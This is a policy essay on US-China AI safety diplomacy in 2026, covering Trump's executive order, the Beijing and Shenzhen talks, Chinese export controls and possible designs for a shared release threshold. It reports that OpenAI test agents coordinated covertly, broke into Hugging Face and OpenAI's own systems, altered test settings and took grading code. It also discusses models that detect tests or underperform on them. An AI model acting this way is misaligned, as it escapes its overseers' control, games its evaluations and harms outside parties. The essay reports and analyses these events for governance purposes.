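Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Trump and Xi still agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman mentioned development, governance and the common welfare, but did not name a specific danger.

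On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the closest the American government has come to a general procedure for AI models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) explain in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that officials use a classified process to designate certain models as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval.

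A developer that took part might publish its model a few weeks later than it otherwise would, but it could still publish on day 31 regardless of what officials found. Developers could also decline to take part. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the order doesn't mention testing. It also gives the government's main AI testing agency only a consultative role. The designation process is classified, so it could contain a capability threshold that outsiders haven't seen, but this wouldn't be a release threshold because developers would have no duty to delay.

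The administration may be more willing to restrict individual models than the order suggests. In a separate Brookings article on 1 July, Kerry wrote of an American "embargo" on Anthropic's latest models, which he thought damaged hopes of exporting American AI. Unlike a stated capability threshold that applies to everyone, a restriction on one company's products gives other developers little idea of what would lead to the same treatment.

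### China's new organisation

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. The Venice signers had also wanted an international body, but their aim was for national safety authorities to work together on minimum precautions. China presented its organisation to developing countries mainly as a way to share AI, and no major Western democracy joined, according to Roytburg.

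A Chinese initiative from the same month was closer to the scientists' requests, although it received less attention. At a United Nations technology summit in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and testing resources. Any shared threshold requires shared tests, but the invitation did not commit anyone to act on the results.

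The organisers of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in July, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

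On 19 July, five agents also built on the other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (2026). They changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

The episode matched part of the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, since the agents attacked a real company without a person directing them, but it is harder to say whether the damage was "serious". The break-in also gave both governments an example of an incident they might want to hear about quickly. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing could have mistaken a badly contained test for an American attack.

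OpenAI also disclosed that in June a model had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

US and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in New York on Sunday 20 September, during trade talks between Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions it in one sentence at the end of a report about trade. China's commerce ministry later called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description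 excludes the earlier Geneva talks, which diplomats and security officials held separately from trade.

Bessent said officials also hoped to reach a common understanding of the main risks, including agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). That was a more specific safety agenda than either side had described in May.

Trump was less interested in new limits. On 24 September, shortly before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. Roytburg noticed that Xi's words closely resembled what speakers had told the Security Council the day before, including Bengio, who wanted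 AI that "demonstrably remains under our control".

Two days later the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House renamed the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promised another exchange by November. Stan (2026) observed in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Kratsios welcomed the talks but warned that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts told CBS News that its new working groups might stop disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

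An alert might help the other country defend itself, but it can't serve as a release threshold because it comes after the weights have been released.

### What happened in Shenzhen

The most promising sign for the London signers came on 10 November, when Bessent told an American audience that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to a Reuters report in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing tests would be useful, but it would not commit either side to adopt the other's, let alone to delay a model that does badly. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue had not listed testing before release among its subjects.

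In October, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian had described a slightly different agenda for the November talks. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cited people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that the two countries planned to make progress on specific issues. The article suggested that the countries first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one. Grading risks in this way would be a step towards a threshold, but the article did not propose delaying any model's release.

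Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), China's official account, reported that Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure human control, and that Trump wanted to cooperate on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. In his public remarks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

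Bessent announced the most definite result the next day, on American television. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said, more narrowly, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The narrower version would allow a drone to make small attacks on its own. Yang and Wang did not mention any military agreement, so Bessent is the only public source for it. When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, both governments published the point.

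In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. He did not say that he had asked China to stop its companies from publishing such models.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 17 November, two days before the presidents met, neither government had announced a date. A week later, Gilad Abiri still described the round as scheduled for November in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay on what the two countries should discuss next. Officials may have talked about AI in Shenzhen and counted that as the round, but neither side seems to have published an agenda or results. Abiri thought the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something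 has gone wrong. The London signers had wanted to settle the same question seven months earlier.

Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The summit was probably their last chance to meet the Global Call's deadline, and the United States had already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Did officials listen to the scientists?

The scientists met several Chinese officials in Beijing in March 2024, on the second day of the red lines meeting. In July 2025 Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton. Chen belongs to the Politburo and is a former president of Tsinghua University, where Andrew Yao teaches. The meeting suggests that a senior Chinese leader was willing to appear with a scientist famous for warning that AI may escape human control, but it doesn't show that Hinton changed Chen's mind.

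Official wording also came to resemble the scientists' statements, most closely in the Seoul ministers' phrase about replication. The ministers, or the officials who drafted their text, may well have read the Beijing statement. They could also have got the idea elsewhere, because American testers had been studying autonomous replication since early 2023. Bengio had another way to reach the ministers, because he chaired the international scientific report that the British government had commissioned for the summit.

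Xi's call in Shenzhen for ensuring that AI is "always under human control" is limited evidence that the statements changed China's position. The same Chinese phrase appears in ethical norms that a government advisory committee published in September 2021, two years before the first IDAIS meeting. The phrase therefore didn't originate in the scientists' statements, although Xi may have had more reason to repeat it in 2026.

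The history of that phrase does suggest another kind of influence. The committee's chair, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, later signed IDAIS statements. Scientists like him can advise their own government directly, without a joint statement with foreigners. If Chinese policy resembles what Xue signed, he may have influenced both the policy and the statements, and the resemblance would then be weak evidence that the meetings had an effect.

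Journalists at Yuyuan Tantian also consulted core participants in US–China track-two talks for their article on the November agenda. This is some evidence that people close to the Chinese government wanted to hear from such experts. But the article doesn't identify them as IDAIS scientists, and being consulted for it doesn't mean they had a say in the negotiations.

### What else could explain the change?

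Several other things happened in 2026 that would have pushed the two governments towards talks even if IDAIS had never met.

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the London meeting both came shortly before Trump's June order, so the dates alone can't show which mattered more. The order's contents are more informative. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical systems could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The London signers had asked for something similar, but almost any official would have done the same after learning that one model had helped find thousands of flaws in important software. The order left out the signers' more distinctive request, a delay for models above a threshold.

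The Hugging Face break-in is the most obvious explanation for the incident channel. It happened two months before Bessent proposed the channel, and agents that escape control were among the risks he mentioned. The scientists may also have had some influence, because in 2023 they asked governments to track AI incidents and in 2024 they asked them to report incidents to one another. Perhaps the break-in made officials want a solution, and the scientists, among others, had already suggested one. But governments have used emergency channels since the Cold War, so Bessent probably didn't need the scientists to give him the idea.

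Companies wanted an alert system as well. At the Security Council on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that countries start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check one another's promises, and then set up a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Bessent had made his proposal three days earlier, so these speeches can't have prompted it, though the companies may have lobbied him privately beforehand. Limits on open models would also have suited both companies, but neither government adopted any.

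Trade bargaining probably explains why the talks took the form they did. The officials in charge of AI were also negotiating tariffs, and Roytburg reports that looser American controls on advanced chips were among Xi's main requests in September. A friendly conversation about AI safety requires little of either side and might improve the mood for the other negotiations. But bargaining can't be the whole explanation, because AI safety stayed on the agenda even though the US Commerce Department tightened access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

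The decision to hold official talks also came before the red lines. A commentary from Fudan University traces the talks to the meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, a few weeks after the first IDAIS meeting and four months before the Beijing one.

One way to separate these influences is to look at proposals that few people besides the scientists made. Many people wanted human control, incident alerts and better testing, and the two governments have accepted these or at least agreed to discuss them. Far fewer asked to make market access conditional on an international audit, spend a third of AI research budgets on safety, or delay releasing the weights of models that are very good at hacking, and neither government has agreed to any of these.

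The statements therefore seem to have had a small effect at most. The effect was probably larger in China, where the signers had better access and warnings about self-replication appeared in official documents within six months of the Beijing meeting. In the United States, the change of president in 2025 mattered far more than the statements. The Biden administration accepted thresholds in principle two months after the Beijing statement, but the Trump administration dropped the idea even though the scientists kept asking for it.

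## What limited the scientists' influence?

Vague wording made the scientists' requests harder to adopt, but officials could have added numbers themselves if they had wanted a release threshold. Chinese officials did write numerical limits for AI models in October 2026, mainly to keep valuable technology from leaving the country.

Five other explanations deserve more attention: both governments gain from open models, they distrust each other, the wrong people signed the statements, trade officials run the government talks, and other scientists disagree.

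### What governments gain from open models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described open models as having "geostrategic value", because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt American ones as standards. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models' weights. A release threshold would take that decision away from developers of the most dangerous models, so the scientists were asking the administration to reverse its policy.

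China probably has even more to gain from open release, since its companies make most of the best open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes several benefits. Foreign companies that build on Chinese models may later buy Chinese cloud services, and the publicity helps start-ups find investors and staff. American export controls leave Chinese developers without enough chips to serve customers while training new models, but people who download the weights supply their own chips. The controls have therefore probably given Chinese companies another reason to release weights.

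Open models are also useful in China's diplomacy. Export rules that China proposed in October 2026 would ease transfers for training and technology sharing among members of its World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Yuyuan Tantian. If China kept its best weights private, it would have less to offer those countries.

In a speech in July 2026, Xi said that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster warns against treating that line as a final decision, because Xi turned next to risk and control and ended by asking for better safeguards against losing control of AI. Webster doubts that Beijing will ban open releases for fear of dissidents, since the state already watches Chinese internet users closely, but he thinks a hacking threat to Chinese interests could change the government's position.

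### Both governments restricted models in 2026

If the governments resisted because of their interests, their policies should change when those interests do. Something like this happened in 2026, but it didn't produce the rule the scientists wanted.

In May, Chinese legal experts discussed a three-level system for open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would file paperwork, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models could not be released publicly or could be used only within China. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion. The top level resembles a release threshold, but the system was only a proposal from experts.

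The following month, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. American officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but in early July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

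Around the same time, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best models, both open and closed. Chinese officials worried that Washington might use Mythos against China.

On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and Yuyuan Tantian describe the main rules:

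| What a Chinese company wants to do | Rule in the October draft |
|---|---|
| Export a model trained on China's "core" data | Prohibited |
| Export a model trained on "important" data | Restricted, so the company needs a licence |
| Sell foreigners access through a website, app or API | No export control |
| Publish restricted AI technology as open source | Nearly automatic licence |
| Transfer technology that is already public | No export control |

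The draft also contains numerical criteria, such as more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. A regulator can check the first two fairly easily, but they measure a model's size rather than its danger. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a very capable Chinese model could also stay under the first limit.

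The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, and gave the example of AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. This example is close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. But a nearly automatic licence would do little to stop a developer from publishing the weights of such a model. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about three trillion parameters, less than three weeks after the draft came out.

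Companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day of the announcement, although the full rules were still a draft. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that two leading developers had completed registration by late October. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was still allowing open releases but making clear that it could stop them. That seems right, because registration gives officials advance notice, and they could later decide whether to grant licences instead of issuing them automatically.

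Some companies may keep the weights of their best models private without being ordered to. Alibaba published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but in 2025 it kept those of its largest, Qwen3-Max, private. If more Chinese developers did the same, China would lose less by agreeing to a release threshold, but the threshold would also delay fewer releases.

Both governments were therefore willing to interfere with powerful models, but largely because they feared each other. An order that keeps Mythos away from foreigners doesn't stop an American criminal from misusing it, and a Chinese rule against exporting sensitive data doesn't cover a dangerous model trained on public text. The scientists wanted protection from anyone who might misuse a model, whatever their nationality.

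### Chips and mistrust

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel whose findings Tanner and colleagues summarise. American export controls help preserve this advantage. Chinese officials may therefore suspect that a safety rule is another way to keep China behind, especially a rule about open weights, because it would mostly affect Chinese companies.

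Some American AI safety advocates have strengthened that suspicion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI research and, in the same essay, for stricter limits on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising fear-mongering and confrontation, according to *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). The IDAIS scientists had not asked for chip controls, but in Beijing their request for delays could easily have sounded like part of the same campaign.

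Yuyuan Tantian had set a condition for the talks at the end of August, writing that Washington must first prove that American AI companies faced the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also wanted the two countries to decide together which problems were real security threats and which were "mere technological competition", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

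The demand for equal treatment is reasonable, because a Chinese company shouldn't have to delay a model when an American company can publish a similar one. Separating threats from competition is harder, because a model that finds flaws in hospital software is a valuable product but also dangerous in a criminal's hands. Each government will be tempted to call such a model a threat only when it comes from the other country.

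The condition turned out to be a bargaining position, since the official dialogue began three weeks later while the United States still had no federal law requiring such audits. The talks also went ahead despite a July dispute over Chinese models and possible American sanctions, which Pakistan Today's *US-China AI dispute threatens safety dialogue* (2026) said could derail them.

Chip controls caused another argument in November. The US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because it thought the chips might end up in China. Data centres anywhere in the world would also need a licence to sell large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. China accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and promised to retaliate if necessary, according to *China-US tech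 tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Trump landed in Shenzhen hours later, and he and Xi still discussed AI.

Sceptics in Washington worry that China will use talks to gain time or learn American secrets. Former US officials replied in July that the United States would learn a lot too. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing, called dialogue a form of "self-preservation". She argued that talks let Americans see where China is heading and where it is succeeding or failing, and that without them the United States would lose a chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

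Chu's argument is a good answer to Americans who think that talking is a favour to China, but it's less helpful to the scientists because it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. Suppose a Chinese laboratory reports that its new model broke into 15 of 20 test networks. American scientists would treat the result as a warning about misuse, but American intelligence officers would also use it to estimate what the Chinese military could do. A Chinese laboratory could use the same result from an American one in both ways.

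*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found some common ground. Both sides worried about unreliable systems and a lack of transparency, and both wanted many different groups to take part in governing AI. A complete clash of values is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of a threshold. But a government can support reliable AI without asking any company to give up a release.

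James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that the two sides are ready for anything like arms control. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he told a Brookings audience in October that they see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He suggested discussing standards and guidelines instead. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought technical exchanges could improve safety before either side accepted binding limits. For example, specialists could compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

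Mistrust does more to explain what the governments agreed to than whether they met, since they kept meeting despite their disputes. Each country can warn the other about an accident without giving up an advantage, but a company that delays a model might lose customers to a foreign competitor that doesn't.

### Who signed, and whom did they represent?

The signatory lists partly support the complaint that the wrong people took part. Only a few signers were serving officials, and none of them listed a US government post. No head of a leading American AI company signed any of the first four statements.

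But such executives probably wouldn't have changed American policy by signing. By September 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei that AI development should slow down so that safety research could catch up, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Both men were also due to attend the state dinner for Xi in Washington. Trump still rejected a slowdown and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

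The executives were asking for something different from the London signers, who wanted to delay particular models. Still, if the heads of three leading American AI companies couldn't persuade Trump to slow development, they probably wouldn't have done so by signing an IDAIS statement.

Companies had better access to leaders. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the G7 leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. Bengio also had an official platform, as co-chair of the UN scientific panel, but the panel chose not to recommend policies because its chairs thought that would make its evidence look political. He could still ask governments to delay a model as an IDAIS signer, but that role gave him no official authority, and he could not make the same request when presenting evidence to 193 countries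 as co-chair.

It's harder to tell how freely the Chinese scientists could speak. They depend on the state more than Western professors do. By July 2026, China had also extended travel restrictions to leading AI specialists at private companies, according to a headline in The Straits Times. Scientists who need permission to attend future meetings have a reason to be careful about what they say. But this evidence is indirect and doesn't show that anyone told an IDAIS signer what to say.

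Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the London statement, which asked for some open models to be delayed, while their government was promoting openness. This suggests that they had some freedom to disagree. However, according to Yuyuan Tantian, Chinese officials began preparing the new export rules in the first half of 2026. The two scientists may have known that the government was becoming more cautious, in which case signing took less courage.

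If Chinese scientists do have to stay close to official policy, their signatures may reveal more about their government's position than Western scientists' signatures do. An American professor can sign almost any statement without attracting the White House's attention, but a prominent Chinese scientist is unlikely to sign one that Beijing finds intolerable. The Chinese scientist's signature therefore shows roughly what the government will allow people to discuss, but not that it will adopt what the statement proposes.

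Track-two talks have a general weakness, which is that their unofficial participants can develop ideas before leaders approve an official dialogue but can't give that approval themselves. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said at the October event that it matters to have an official dialogue with a "green light from the top in China".

The IDAIS signers also don't formally represent their profession. People who think extreme risks are far-fetched have little reason to attend a meeting about preventing them, and the choice of guests probably explains some of the agreement between Chinese and Western signers.

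### Trade officials in charge

The officials running the US–China dialogue have a different job from the scientists. The US Treasury leads the American side, and trade negotiators lead the Chinese side. Scott Bessent presented the talks in November as a way to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings while the two countries kept competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

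The arrangement is similar within each country. Trump's June order put the Treasury and two security agencies ahead of the standards agency that houses CAISI, although CAISI already has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Tanner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new system would use that work or duplicate it. In China, the commerce ministry led the summer meetings with AI companies, but it drafted the October export rules with the science ministry (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

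Trade negotiators are used to exchanging one concession for another. That could help if China agreed to delay the release of some open models in return for more chips. But a safety rule agreed in exchange for soybean purchases may lapse when the soybean deal ends.

The US and Chinese governments also need results quickly, because their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a consultant who attended the business meetings in Shenzhen, said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy. A release threshold would require months of work on tests that few trade officials understand.

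There are good objections to this explanation. Bessent is close to the president, unlike a laboratory director at the standards agency. Diplomats and security officials led the 2024 Geneva talks, which produced even less. A finance minister can also bring scientists, and they would have plenty to do under the plan to compare methods for testing models.

A bigger problem is that the trade channel didn't hold its first AI dialogue until September 2026. By then the Trump administration had rejected mandatory approval of models, and China had published two versions of its safety framework, neither of which set a release threshold. Trade officials may have limited what happened afterwards, but they can't have caused those earlier decisions.

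### Scientists who disagree

Governments could also find distinguished scientists who disagreed with the signers. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, but has long dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity and has argued for open models. Mozilla published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, the date IDAIS gives for its own first statement. LeCun and Andrew Ng signed Mozilla's statement. They acknowledged that open models could be misused, but rejected the idea that tight corporate control was the only way to prevent large-scale harm.

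AI researchers are divided over how dangerous the technology is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many researchers therefore share the IDAIS signers' concern, but the signers can't claim to speak for the whole field.

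A narrower objection probably had more influence on policy. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that existing research had not established the marginal risk of open models, though it didn't claim they were harmless. In its advice that July, the US Commerce Department similarly said there wasn't enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

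That was a reasonable position in 2024. By the summer of 2026, the government tests of Kimi K3 had provided much better evidence of danger. If missing evidence had been the main obstacle, the US government should have become more interested in a threshold for hacking ability. Instead, its June order let developers release their models regardless of what the testers found.

Disagreement among scientists probably mattered less in China, where officials had already warned about self-replication and power seeking in 2024. But those officials still set no threshold for withholding model weights.

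### How well does each explanation fit?

The governments' own interests are the best-supported explanation. The American plan defended the developer's right to publish, and China's draft rules made open-source exports easy. This explanation also fits the exceptions to that openness, because both governments became stricter when they thought a rival might benefit from a model.

Mistrust between the United States and China ranks second among the reasons the scientists had limited influence. It explains well why the official talks concentrate on warnings and avoid limits. But either country could have set a threshold for its own developers without trusting the other.

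Disagreement among scientists was the third most important limit on their influence, well behind the first two. It probably helped keep open weights unrestricted in the United States in 2024, but it can't explain why better evidence changed so little two years later.

The role of trade officials ranks fourth because their channel opened late. It could rank higher if the next rounds of talks produce trade deals but nothing on testing.

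The idea that the wrong people signed is the weakest explanation for the scientists' limited influence, at least on the American side, where more powerful people asked Trump for restraint and failed to persuade him. On the Chinese side, the evidence is too thin to rank the explanations confidently, since nobody outside the government knows what the scientists told officials in private.

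## What would a shared release threshold look like, and could each side check it?

The United States and China both gain from open models and distrust each other, so a shared release threshold would have to require little sacrifice from either and be hard to cheat. Neither government has published a design for one. The table lists three possible designs, from weakest to strongest, with made-up numbers. With common tests, the two countries would measure models' hacking ability the same way but choose their own cut-offs. With matching rules, each would write the same cut-off into its own law and tell the other before a dangerous model came out. With a compact, they would agree on the cut-off and let outsiders test the models.

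| | Common tests | Matching rules | Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each country for its own developers | Each country's regulator for its own developers | A joint panel of testers, whose results bind both regulators |
| What triggers a delay | Whatever score that country chooses | A 50% success rate, measured at home | A 50% success rate, measured by the panel |
| How long it lasts | Whatever that country chooses | 90 days, with 30 days' notice to the other government before release | 90 days, plus one 90-day extension for each government |
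| What ends it | Whatever that country chooses | The home regulator, after a repeat test | A repeat test, the time limit, or the release of an equally capable model elsewhere |

### One model under each design

Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model called Heron and plans to publish its weights on 1 April. Testers remove Heron's refusals, train it further for hacking and let it attack 40 practice networks. It breaks into 24 of them, or 60%.

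Suppose the two countries have only common tests, and the American cut-off is 50% while the Chinese one is 70%. An American company whose model scored about 60%, as Heron did, would have to wait, but Heron's Chinese developer publishes on schedule, and criminals in both countries can download the model the same day. American testers then repeat the test. If they also get about 60%, the two governments know they are measuring the same thing. If they get 90%, they can look for the cause, such as better tools or longer attempts, before it matters for another model. Common tests wouldn't delay Heron's release, but both of the stronger designs would need them.

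Under matching rules, China's regulator would make the company wait 90 days, until 30 June. Meanwhile, the makers of hospital and bank software use Heron on the company's servers to find and fix flaws. The regulator then repeats the test on practice networks that include only the repairs most users have installed. Heron gets into 14 of the 40, or 35%, so the delay ends. American officials receive notice on 31 May and reply that American water companies are behind with their repairs. China's regulator can wait longer, but it doesn't have to.

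*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives a good reason for states to adopt matching rules. A state that takes precautions alone still faces the hazards from other states' AI systems, and it may have weakened its own AI industry for nothing.

The notice should give Heron's score and release date, but not the flaws it found. A list of unrepaired flaws in American water systems would help any government's hackers, so the company should send the list only to the people who maintain the software.

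Under a compact, testers from both countries examine Heron together, perhaps in a third country such as Singapore. The first delay again ends on 30 June, but the American government can use its extension to prolong it to 28 September. If a French company publishes an equally capable model on 1 August, Heron's delay ends that day, because holding Heron back would no longer protect many people.

Allowing each government one extension is a compromise. If both governments had to approve a release, either could block a rival's model forever. If blocking a release required both to object, the home government could always let its own company publish. One extension each gives the worried government some time and the developer a final date, at most 270 days after the planned release. That might be long enough for hacking risks, since many repairs take weeks or months, but it would be too short for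 biological weapons.

A delay also creates a new worry, that the Chinese government might already be using Heron while the public waits for it. American officials would suspect Chinese hackers of using it to attack flaws that American companies hadn't repaired yet, and Chinese officials would suspect the same about an American model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors who looked only at a company's public products wouldn't find a secret hacking operation. Giving defenders in both countries access on the same day would reduce the problem, but neither government could be sure that the other wasn't already using the model.

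### What each side could see for itself

Publication is easy to check. If a company promised to wait until 30 June and put the weights online in May, others would know within hours. Unlike missiles kept in breach of an arms control treaty, a public release can't be hidden, because anyone can download the weights.

Outsiders could also check that the company published the same model that was tested. A *hash* is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one weight changes the hash. The testers would publish the hash of the model they examined, and anyone who downloaded Heron could calculate the hash of their copy and compare the two. A company that made a last-minute correction would have to have the model tested again.

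Honest testing is much harder to confirm. The company could give Heron poor tools, stop its attempts early or train it to fail at tasks that look like the test. It could also repeat the test until Heron scored below the cut-off. If Heron has a 60% chance of breaking into each network, it has about a 7% chance of getting into fewer than 20 of the 40 by chance. A company that ran the whole test ten times would have about a 54% chance of getting at least one score below the cut-off, and it could publish that score, accurately, without mentioning the others.

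Registering each test in advance and reporting it in detail would both make this trick harder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends that testers record the version of the system, the setup, the effort made to bring out its abilities and what counted as success. After Heron's release, anyone could use such a report to repeat the company's test. If independent testers kept getting about 24 successes when the company had reported 15, the company would have to explain the difference. The discovery would come too late to prevent Heron's release, but the regulator could insist on outside testing of the company's next model. Closed models don't offer this check, because outsiders can't test them without the developer's cooperation.

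Repeating a test doesn't help if the model behaves differently when tested. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that one of Anthropic's Claude models often stated in its output that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the test results weren't reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions. If Heron detects the practice networks and underperforms on them, it may do so for every tester. Retraining it to succeed at hacking should make this less likely, because the training rewards it for trying. New tasks that look more like real networks would help too, but no tester can currently rule out a hidden ability.

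### Dong Ting's case for proof over promises

Dong Ting, an associate professor at CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the track-two talks with Brookings, thinks rivals can cooperate before they trust each other. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) points out that Cold War negotiators used seismic monitoring, satellite pictures and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

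Dong thinks Chinese officials see safety tests built around American closed models as serving the companies that sell those models. American officials are not much reassured by a Chinese safety pledge that outsiders cannot check. Dong also complains that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy. This is a serious objection to a threshold written in Washington and offered to Beijing, even a sensible one, and a reason to have scientists from both countries write the tests.

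Dong wants third parties to run repeatable tests before a model is released, and cryptography to prove what happened without revealing the weights. After release, AI systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. A criminal who has downloaded Heron won't keep such records, although a closed developer can. Dong concludes that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

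### Testing a model without seeing it

When an outsider tests a model before release, the company doesn't want to give a foreign tester the model's weights, its most valuable file, and the tester doesn't want to show the company the questions, because the company could train the model on them. Casper and Mindermann suggest "double-blind" testing, in which the tester can't see the weights and the company can't see which tests are run.

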